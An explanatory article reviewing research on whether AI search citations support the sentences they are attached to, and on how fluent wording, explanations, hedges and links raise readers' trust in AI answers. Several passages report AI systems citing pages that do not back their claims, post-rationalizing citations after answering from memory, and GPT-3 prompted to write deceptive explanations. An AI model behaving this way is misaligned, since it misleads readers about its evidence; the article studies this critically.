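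A cited page can fail to support a sentence because of a fault in the search, the writing or the linking. The search may return pages on a neighbouring topic. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) describes a search on whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, which returned results about biological evolution. The model may also write more than the page supports. In another example from the paper, an answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The linked NASA page reported that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, which is not the same as photographing one.

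A sentence may also have come from somewhere other than the linked page. A model can answer from its training data and then pick a page that matches the answer, which researchers call post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with the capital of Germany. A model that learned the answer in training may cite a page that names Berlin as the capital. That citation is correct, but the model could have answered without the page. If the model instead cites a page that merely mentions Berlin, the citation is wrong even though the answer is right.

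In *Cited but Unused* (2026), van Dort and Heuss examined the inner workings of a model with eight billion parameters. They found that it chose its citations by shallow rules of thumb, in parallel with writing the answer. This is some evidence that models choose citations this way, but it comes from one fairly small model, and the large commercial ones may differ.

Training a model to search well doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, with the models they were built from. Eleven of twelve comparisons showed no clear change in how often the models post-rationalized, and in the twelfth the trained agent did it 3 percentage points more often. The rewards did not depend on whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

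### Two measures of support

Liu and colleagues introduced the two measures that most later work builds on:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that need support

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Every sentence about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic". A page that backs only part of a sentence still counts towards precision if no single cited page backs the whole sentence but the cited pages together do.

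The following answer is invented, and so are its three linked pages, A, B and C.

| Sentence | Link | What the page contains | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A German tenant can object to a termination that would cause unjustifiable hardship. | A | This rule | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Since January 2025, an email has been enough for the objection. | B, C | B: text form has been enough since January 2025. C: an email is text form. | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
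| The objection must reach the landlord at least two months before the tenancy ends. | C | Nothing about deadlines | No | 0 of 1 |
| A landlord who still wants the tenant out must sue for eviction. | None | | No | |

All four sentences are true, but only two have full support, so citation recall is 50 percent. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75 percent.

Recall and precision should be read together because an answer can score well on one and badly on the other. An answer that linked every sentence to every page on the internet would have high recall but very low precision. If an answer had twenty sentences and only one good link, its precision would be perfect but its recall would be 5 percent.

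Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023, and 34 people judged the answers. Recall averaged 51.5 percent and precision 74.5 percent, about the same as in the invented answer.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
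| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat pulls the average recall down a lot. The other three engines average 65 percent.

The judges rated usefulness before they checked any citations, much as an ordinary reader would. The engine with the least precise citations got the highest rating, and Bing Chat, whose citations were the most precise, got the lowest. The correlation between precision and usefulness was −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which makes citations precise almost automatically, but copied text may not answer the question. When asked about the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

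That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on four averages, and the ratings differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. It doesn't show that readers of any one engine preferred its badly cited answers. The low support rates are a more reliable finding, though they apply to products from early 2023.

### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a program that splits a medical answer into statements and checks each one against the answer's sources. The researchers ran it on seven models with 800 questions, producing 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses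 contained at least one unsupported statement.

The figures for responses look worse than those for statements because a single unsupported statement makes the whole response fail, even when nine out of ten statements are supported.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), which describes an earlier round of the same research, gives examples. GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and can require a lower dose. Another answer stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but cited a source with the opposite conclusion. Both cited pages were real and on the right subject.

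In that earlier round, most models without search also gave many links that did not work. Search solved this, but how well the cited pages supported the answers still varied with the source of the questions. GPT-4 with search did best on questions based on medical reference sites and worst on questions from a Reddit forum where laypeople ask doctors for advice. The cited pages fully supported only 30 percent of its answers to the Reddit questions.

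### Two audits of AI Overviews

Two studies of Google's AI Overviews seem to disagree sharply. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11.0 percent of claims were unsupported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only 56.7 percent of cited statements were supported, leaving 43.3 percent unsupported.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
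|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13 March to 21 April | 16 to 18 September |
| Searches | 55,393 trending queries | 3,611 health questions |
| Searches that produced an Overview | 13.7% | 96.4% |
| Items checked | 98,020 single claims | 12,175 paragraphs or bullet points with links |
| Pages checked for each item | All readable pages the Overview cited | Only the pages linked to that item |
| Checking model | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
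| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Xu and colleagues found that 4.1 percent of the claims either conflicted with their sources or concerned points on which the cited pages contradicted each other. For example, one Overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Another 7.0 percent of the claims did not come up at all in the text the researchers had retrieved. One such claim was that the ticket site AXS was selling tickets to the Coachella festival, but none of the pages cited for it mentioned AXS.

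Agnoli and colleagues divided their Overviews into 24,060 statements. About half had links that the researchers could check. Another 20.8 percent were factual statements with no link, 17.8 percent were headings or conversational text, and 10.9 percent were undecided because the researchers couldn't read one of the linked pages. The 56.7 percent support rate applies only to the statements with links that could be checked. Citation recall also includes factual statements without a link and counts them as unsupported. By that measure, about 40 percent of the factual statements had support, excluding the undecided ones.

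#### Why the figures differ

Differences between the queries probably explain less of the gap than one would expect. More than half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sports, and many asked for a simple fact such as a date. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations from OpenAI, whose questions average 44 words. But when they looked only at single questions of up to 44 words, the uncorrected support rate rose just from 47.1 to 49.9 percent. The subject doesn't explain the gap either, because health had the highest support rate of any category in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 94.8 percent of claims. That category included only 74 Overviews, however, and trending health searches may be much easier than the HealthBench questions.

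The results also depend on what a study counts as one item. Xu and colleagues split a short Overview about the American football draft into 13 claims, including the start time of each session and the name of each channel. One page with the schedule could support most of them. Agnoli and colleagues treated a paragraph or bullet point as one statement, which passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. A sentence passed only if a single stretch of one linked page supported it.

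In the invented tenancy answer, the sentence about email needs both page B and page C, so it would probably fail the health audit's test. It would probably pass the test used by Xu and colleagues, who gave their checker all the pages cited for a sentence together. If page A also mentioned the two-month deadline, the sentence about the deadline would pass the health audit's test because one of the answer's links contains the information. It would fail Xu and colleagues' test because its own link leads to page C. Their test is closer to what happens when a reader clicks the link beside a sentence.

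Even specialists can confuse individual statements with whole responses. One version of Xu and colleagues' paper reports that a 2025 evaluation found "between 50% and 90% of response statements" not fully supported. That evaluation appears to be SourceCheckup, where the range describes whole responses.

The two audits also handled unreadable pages differently. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on YouTube, Reddit, Facebook and similar sites, so a claim that came from a video could count as unsupported. If those pages actually supported every unsupported claim in the Overviews that linked to them, the rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0 to about 5.3 percent. Weather claims were also hard to check, because Google takes current temperatures from a data feed and the numbers on the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it. Only 48 percent of claims passed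 in the climate category, which was mostly weather searches.

When Agnoli and colleagues couldn't read one of the pages linked to a statement, they counted the statement as supported if another linked page supported it and excluded it if none did. This tends to raise their support rate, since some of the excluded statements were presumably unsupported. Their treatment of unreadable pages therefore narrows the gap between the audits.

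#### Correcting for a strict checker

Both audits used software to do the checking. Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 of Grok's verdicts. The reviewers agreed with 98 and found that Grok had overrated the support in the other two. HallOumi was less reliable, and most of its errors were supported statements that it marked as unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues judged 100 statements by hand and found 67 supported and 33 unsupported. HallOumi correctly identified 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1 percent, its sensitivity) and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (90.9 percent, its specificity).

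These two rates make it possible to work back from HallOumi's verdicts to the likely true share, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

HallOumi passed 47.1 percent of the statements, so the calculation is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670, or 56.7 percent.

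This can be checked in reverse. If 56.7 of every 100 statements are really supported, HallOumi passes 76.1 percent of those, or about 43. It also wrongly passes 9.1 percent of the other 43.3, or about 4. These add up to the 47 it actually passed.

The error rates come from only 100 statements, so the corrected figure has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 45.3 to 68.6 percent. Even at the top of that interval, nearly a third of the cited statements would lack support. The method also assumes that HallOumi makes errors at the same rates on the other 12,000 statements.

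The correction closes roughly a quarter of the gap between the two audits. Nobody has applied both methods to the same Overviews, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the questions, the size of the items or the choice of pages.

### Good sources and unsupported sentences

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources in AI Overviews was largely independent of whether the claims had support, though a reader might expect the two to go together. They scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.000 and Facebook at 0.407. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page. Sports Overviews cited slightly more credible sites than health Overviews (0.748 against 0.737), but a smaller share of the claims in sports Overviews had support.

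Better sources can reduce the number of answers that faithfully repeat nonsense, such as the one about microscopic bees, but they can't stop a model from adding something that the page doesn't contain. The page cited for the false statement about the Webb telescope belonged to NASA, and a better source would have been hard to find.

The audits disagree about whether AI search cites better sources than ordinary search returns. Agnoli and colleagues scored individual health pages on criteria such as a named expert, a visible date and disclosure of funding. The pages cited in AI Overviews did slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria. Xu and colleagues rated whole websites and found that the AI-cited ones scored higher, but this advantage disappeared under one of three alternative credibility scores.

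### Support and accuracy come apart

Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether well-supported Overviews gave better medical answers. For each HealthBench question, doctors had listed what an answer should and should not contain, with points for each item. Stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections might add 7 points, and recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one might subtract 8. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. In an earlier comparison, it had agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with each other.

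| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 38.2% of available points |
| Accuracy | 54.2% of available points |
| Completeness | 21.6% of available points |
| Communication quality | 64.7% of available points |
| Contained a specific claim that doctors had marked as inaccurate or potentially harmful | 22.2% of 2,065 Overviews |
| Referred an emergency to care with suitable urgency | 94.9% of 413 Overviews |

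Of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost, 89 percent were for missing content and only 11 percent for errors, so the accuracy score does not mean that 46 percent of the statements were false. The Overviews were also short, averaging 283 words, while the doctors had written their criteria for somewhat longer chatbot answers. The 22.2 percent is more worrying because it counts Overviews that contained a mistake doctors had specifically warned against.

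The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the combined score for accuracy and completeness (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The 320 Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4 percent on average, and those with citations scored 39.2 percent. Among the shorter questions, the correlation was slight, at 0.06, and too weak to be useful.

Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The cited pages may themselves be outdated or depart from medical consensus. Google's model may rely mainly on what it learned in training. Or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, which would be post-rationalization on a very large scale. The study does not show which explanation is right, because that would require comparing the same model's answers with and without search.

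Another explanation for the weak relationship between the medical scores and support is that the scores depended mostly on what an Overview left out, while support concerns only what it included. HallOumi's errors and the small number of checkable statements in each Overview, about four, would weaken any correlation further. The result is good evidence that a reader can't judge the quality of a health Overview by how well its links support its statements. It is weaker evidence that supported statements are no more likely to be true than unsupported ones.

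The AI company Oumi analyzed answers to 4,326 Google searches for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* dates the two rounds of testing to October and February. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not completely support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 to 40 percent of all searches, even though accuracy improved.

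Google responded that the study has "serious holes". HallOumi is Oumi's own checker, and Agnoli and colleagues found it too strict, so both support figures may be too low. That strictness wouldn't explain why support fell while accuracy rose, unless the newer model paraphrases more freely and the checker handles paraphrase badly.

### What a click can settle

A working link shows that the source exists, but not that it supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also asks whether the source is good enough for what the reader wants to do.

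One health question came from a parent whose child had bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for it contained this advice. A parent who checked those pages would learn that they did not support the instruction, but not whether it was right. Many unsupported statements are true, like the one about the two-month deadline in the tenancy answer, so it is sensible to check the claim in another source before following or rejecting it.

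If the page does contain the claim, the reader knows the model didn't make it up. But the page can still be wrong or out of date, as a pre-2025 commentary on tenancy law would be. Finding the claim also doesn't show the reader what the answer left out, and the health Overviews lost far more points for omissions than for errors. A reader who has opened a good medical page will therefore often gain more from reading the rest of it than from confirming the claim.

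In the health audit, 17.6 percent of the Overviews for high-risk questions had no sources, compared with 6.4 percent for low-risk ones. The difference was smaller for short questions, at 7.5 percent compared with 4.3 percent.

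## How confident wording and explanations raise belief

A reader who doesn't open the cited pages has to judge an answer by its text. Ease of reading, length, a confident tone and stated reasons can make the text more believable without making it more likely to be true.

### Fluency and repetition

People tend to take processing fluency, the ease with which they read and understand a text, as a sign that the text is true. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999) with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some appeared in colours that stood out against a white background, others in colours that were harder to read. Although colour is no evidence of truth, people judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often.

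Repetition also raises belief. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings of the repeated statements rose over the sessions, whether the statements were true or false. A familiar sentence is easier to process, so the two effects may share a cause.

Both effects are modest, and researchers have mostly measured them on short statements whose truth the participants didn't know. People can also learn to reverse the link between ease and truth. In experiments that Christian Unkelbach published in 2007, participants began to judge easy-to-read statements false after practising on items where the easy ones tended to be false. Reber and Schwarz varied the colour of single sentences, not the quality of an argument, so applying their result to a chatbot's paragraphs requires some extrapolation.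 Experiments with AI answers provide more direct evidence.

### What readers think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer, but did not show this to participants.

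In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, while readers' estimates were higher for it only 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and perfect judgement 100%. The models' confidence therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

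Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right, and people used to better answers could reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

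In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence and three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers had more confidence in longer explanations and seem to have used length itself as a sign of quality. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference too small to matter.

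The researchers then used the existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. They kept only the ratings where a reader had happened to see "I am not sure" with a low-confidence answer, "I am somewhat sure" with a medium-confidence one, or "I am sure" with a high-confidence one. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

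But the readers' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33 percent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 percent. A tenant who reads "I'm not sure this is still the law" is better off, because he can look up the statute or ask an advice centre.

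### Explanations for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an explanation from that of a bare verdict. Each of the 589 American participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), received feedback from an AI and could then revise their ratings. Some people got only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also got a reason.

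GPT-3 wrote the reasons, and the researchers instructed it to make half of them deceptive. To get the deceptive reasons, they had the model complete "This is TRUE because" for false headlines and "This is FALSE because" for true ones. The table shows the effects on belief in points on the five-point scale.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
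| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations clearly added to the effect, but the verdict alone produced roughly 70 percent of it. People were also easier to talk out of believing true headlines than into believing false ones.

The paper's title refers to another comparison, in which people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, and deceptive explanations may have had more room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The result therefore doesn't show that a false argument is more convincing than an equally good true one.

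The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. People believed false headlines less when the argument for them was invalid, but validity made no clear difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This could help with some errors, but not with the tenancy answer, which follows logically from an outdated premise.

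Trust in AI made people more susceptible to wrong verdicts given without an explanation, but it didn't measurably increase the added effect of a deceptive explanation. This fits the idea that an argument can persuade readers who have no special trust in its source. Scores on a test of whether people stop to reflect before answering didn't predict resistance to deception. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, though some may have overrated their knowledge.

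A given wrong explanation should mislead a reader in the same way whether a model wrote it on instruction or by mistake, because readers saw only the finished text, not the instruction behind it. A mistaken model can produce the same kind of text. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that once a model has produced an answer, it writes whatever reasons make that answer likely, much as GPT-3 did after "This is TRUE because".

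The size of the effect may differ with current chatbots. Danry and colleagues generated five explanations of each kind per headline and selected the ones closest to the topic and least repetitive, so the text was better than GPT-3's average output. Their participants also received wrong feedback far more often than users of a current chatbot would. People who mostly get good answers may be less suspicious of a bad one.

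### Medical and legal advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. Four doctors rated 56 percent of the model's answers as highly accurate and 44 percent as less accurate. Laypeople then read unlabeled answers from doctors and from the model. They could not tell them apart, identifying the source correctly only 50 to 53 percent of the time.

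In a second experiment, people rated the model's less accurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the potentially harmful advice in those less accurate answers. An answer could count as "low accuracy" without being wrong, for example if one doctor graded it accurate and the other three chose "maybe".

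Fluency may explain part of this result. People found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors' (about 4.5 against 4.3 on a five-point scale), although the answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula. The formula is based on features like word and sentence length, so it would not detect careless writing. One doctor's advice on taping an athlete's fingers misspelled "if" as "iif" and "circulation" as "circulaiton", while the model's version had no such errors.

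The same preference appears with legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 laypeople in total. People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than from a lawyer. Another group could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so people did not favour the AI's advice simply because they couldn't notice a difference. The experiments did not measure whether the advice was right, and a preference for AI advice does no harm where that advice is better.

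### Where a confident tone is not the explanation

Some evidence suggests that a confident tone doesn't fully explain why people believe AI. In one study, a HealthTap patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor's answer began with a flat "No" and explained that such air usually comes from a collapsed lung. The AI-generated answer was that surgery might help, though this was "not guaranteed". The doctor sounded more certain, so a confident tone can't explain the appeal of at least some of the AI answers in that study.

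Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the tone of LLM explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter saw only that prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

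People followed the AI significantly more often when they got a neutral explanation than when they got only the prediction. The increase narrowly missed statistical significance with the persuasive explanation and tapered off with the extremely persuasive one. Marusich and colleagues note that the extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. Research on AI persuasion similarly found that markers of conviction did not explain the AI's advantage.

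None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least about as much as on right ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Ordinary readers seldom get such prompt feedback, and without it the persuasive versions might have worked better.

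Readers' expectations also affect how much they trust a text. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, people trusted the model's highly accurate answers more when told that a doctor had given them. Other expectations come from experience. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 49 percent reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a slight loss and 31 percent a significant one. Some trusted answers less when being correct mattered more. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported only 70 to 80 percent trust when the answer had to be correct. The survey recruited respondents through a university's channels, LinkedIn and emails, so these percentages may not hold for users in general.

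### Which hedges work

Tone may be only part of the explanation, but developers can change it fairly easily, most obviously by having the model express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
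| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The phrase "I would answer it's" expresses neither doubt nor certainty, yet people relied on it as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's", so leaving out a hedge can itself encourage reliance. The exact figures deserve some caution because nearly all are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Steyvers and colleagues point out that the trivia task was simulated, without real model answers. The phrases may also have a larger effect without a supporting argument than at the start of a long explanation.

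*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in longer answers. The 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. Some overreliance remained, and impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

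*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites Kim and colleagues' experiment as evidence that hedging did not improve accuracy, but Kim and colleagues reported that it did. The paper's own experiment, however, is the clearest test of what happens when hedges are attached to the wrong answers.

One study uses a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one, places it and reports back. The person normally can't see the AI's board. In the study, 210 people viewed recorded moves and said whether they would accept each one or step in. The AI picked the right piece in only about 36 percent of these recordings.

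| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message alone, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, although the AI sounded just as confident. The description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for. A date beside the section number could help readers check the tenancy answer in the same way.

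Well-placed hedges helped further. Acceptance of the wrong moves that carried a hedge fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of right moves fell only slightly. But the researchers had to know which moves were wrong to place these hedges, and a real system that knew this could correct its mistakes instead.

A real system has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, which worked badly in this experiment. Acceptance of hedged right moves dropped from 87 to 49 percent. Acceptance of hedged wrong moves fell from 57 to 41 percent, a change that could be due to chance. People also accepted slightly more of the unhedged wrong moves, 62 percent instead of 56. They may have taken the missing hedge as reassurance, but the rise is too small to be sure.

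These hedges were placed close to randomly. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69 percent) were wrong, compared with about 64 percent of all moves in the study. The experiment therefore shows that badly placed hedges do harm, but not that every hedge based on a model's confidence would fail. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, and matching the wording to that confidence helped readers judge the answers.

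### Why hedges are hard to aim

Good calibration isn't enough to solve this problem. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 answers right and attaches "I'm 75 percent sure" to each. It is perfectly calibrated, but the reader still doesn't know which 25 answers to doubt. To help the reader tell them apart, the model has to express less confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a scenario in which a well-calibrated model gives wrong answers 25 percent of the time. To reduce that to 5 percent by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. If it hedged those answers instead, it would cast doubt on just as many correct ones.

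The hedges that models write unprompted may be even less informative. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research in which such phrases appeared often but did not reliably track how certain the model was. Marking individual uncertain words does not necessarily improve readers' judgement either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), it increased overall agreement with the AI.

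Outside the laboratory, hedges seem to make little difference to what people write next. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7 percent of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The ratio of requests for evidence to acceptances was 10 percent higher after hedged answers than after other answers, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 4 percent higher. For example, if there were 10 requests for every 100 acceptances after other answers, there would be 11 after hedged ones.

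These are correlations, and models may hedge more when users would have questioned the answer anyway. The chat records also don't show whether users opened another website before replying, so they could miss the checking that a hedge should encourage. In conversations about technical problems, users asked for evidence more often but disputed answers less often when the wording was uncertain. Biswas and Lin found that the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the wording and other features of the answer did, though none of these predicted them well.

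## How the presence of citations raises trust

Links should make an answer easier to check, but they can also make it more believable to people who never open them.

A reference is a fairly good sign of care when a person wrote the text. A lawyer who cites a decision knows that the other side may look it up, so inventing one is risky, and readers can reasonably give some credit to a reference they haven't checked. This reasoning is much weaker for a language model, which faces no penalty for adding a false link. A chatbot also writes each answer afresh, so the first reader may be the only person who could check it.

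A 17-year-old interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said that a link makes "it seem like they actually went in and did research". The teenager had previously received links to fake or nonexistent websites.

Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson had 200 people with postgraduate degrees judge research abstracts, some with an irrelevant equation added. On average, people rated the abstracts with the equation higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that laypeople and students were more satisfied with bad explanations of psychological findings when these included an irrelevant statement about the brain, while neuroscience experts were not. Unlike these details,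 links can lead to real evidence, so trusting an answer more because it has them isn't always a mistake.

### Relevant links, random links and no links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a website. Depending on their group, they got answers with no citations, one or five. The citations were either valid or random. Valid citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer, though nobody checked that these pages supported it. Random citations came from other participants' questions.

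People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, or about 0.13 above no citations. The researchers did not test that 0.13 difference directly, although their abstract says the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Their only direct comparison with uncited answers used answers whose random citations people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 average for uncited answers.

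It is also unclear why random citations scored lower than valid ones. Participants saw only a number in brackets, so the two looked the same until they moved the mouse over the number to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 percent). Those few answers could explain the whole gap of 0.27 only if their ratings were nearly 3 points lower, but the checked answers with random citations scored less than one point below the average for cited answers. Trust in the next answers didn't fall after a check either. Much of the gap may therefore reflect chance differences between the two groups of people or the questions they asked.

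If so, the abstract's claim is plausible after all, because a citation that readers don't check can affect their trust only through its appearance. But the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

People gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this through the philosopher Annette Baier's idea of trust as "anti-monitoring", meaning that we watch people less when we trust them. On this view, doubt leads to checking. But checking could also lead to doubt if the web address is disappointing, and a correlation can't show which caused the other.

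### Valid and invalid links in AI search

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and only the presentation differed between groups. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also said whether they would share each answer with a friend.

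| Change in presentation | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Labeling the answer as AI instead of ordinary search | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Highlighting uncertain passages | −0.16 | −0.18 |

Answers with an invalid link scored 0.02 points lower on trust than answers with only valid links, a difference that could be due to chance. With so many ratings, the experiment would probably have detected a drop of even a tenth of a point.

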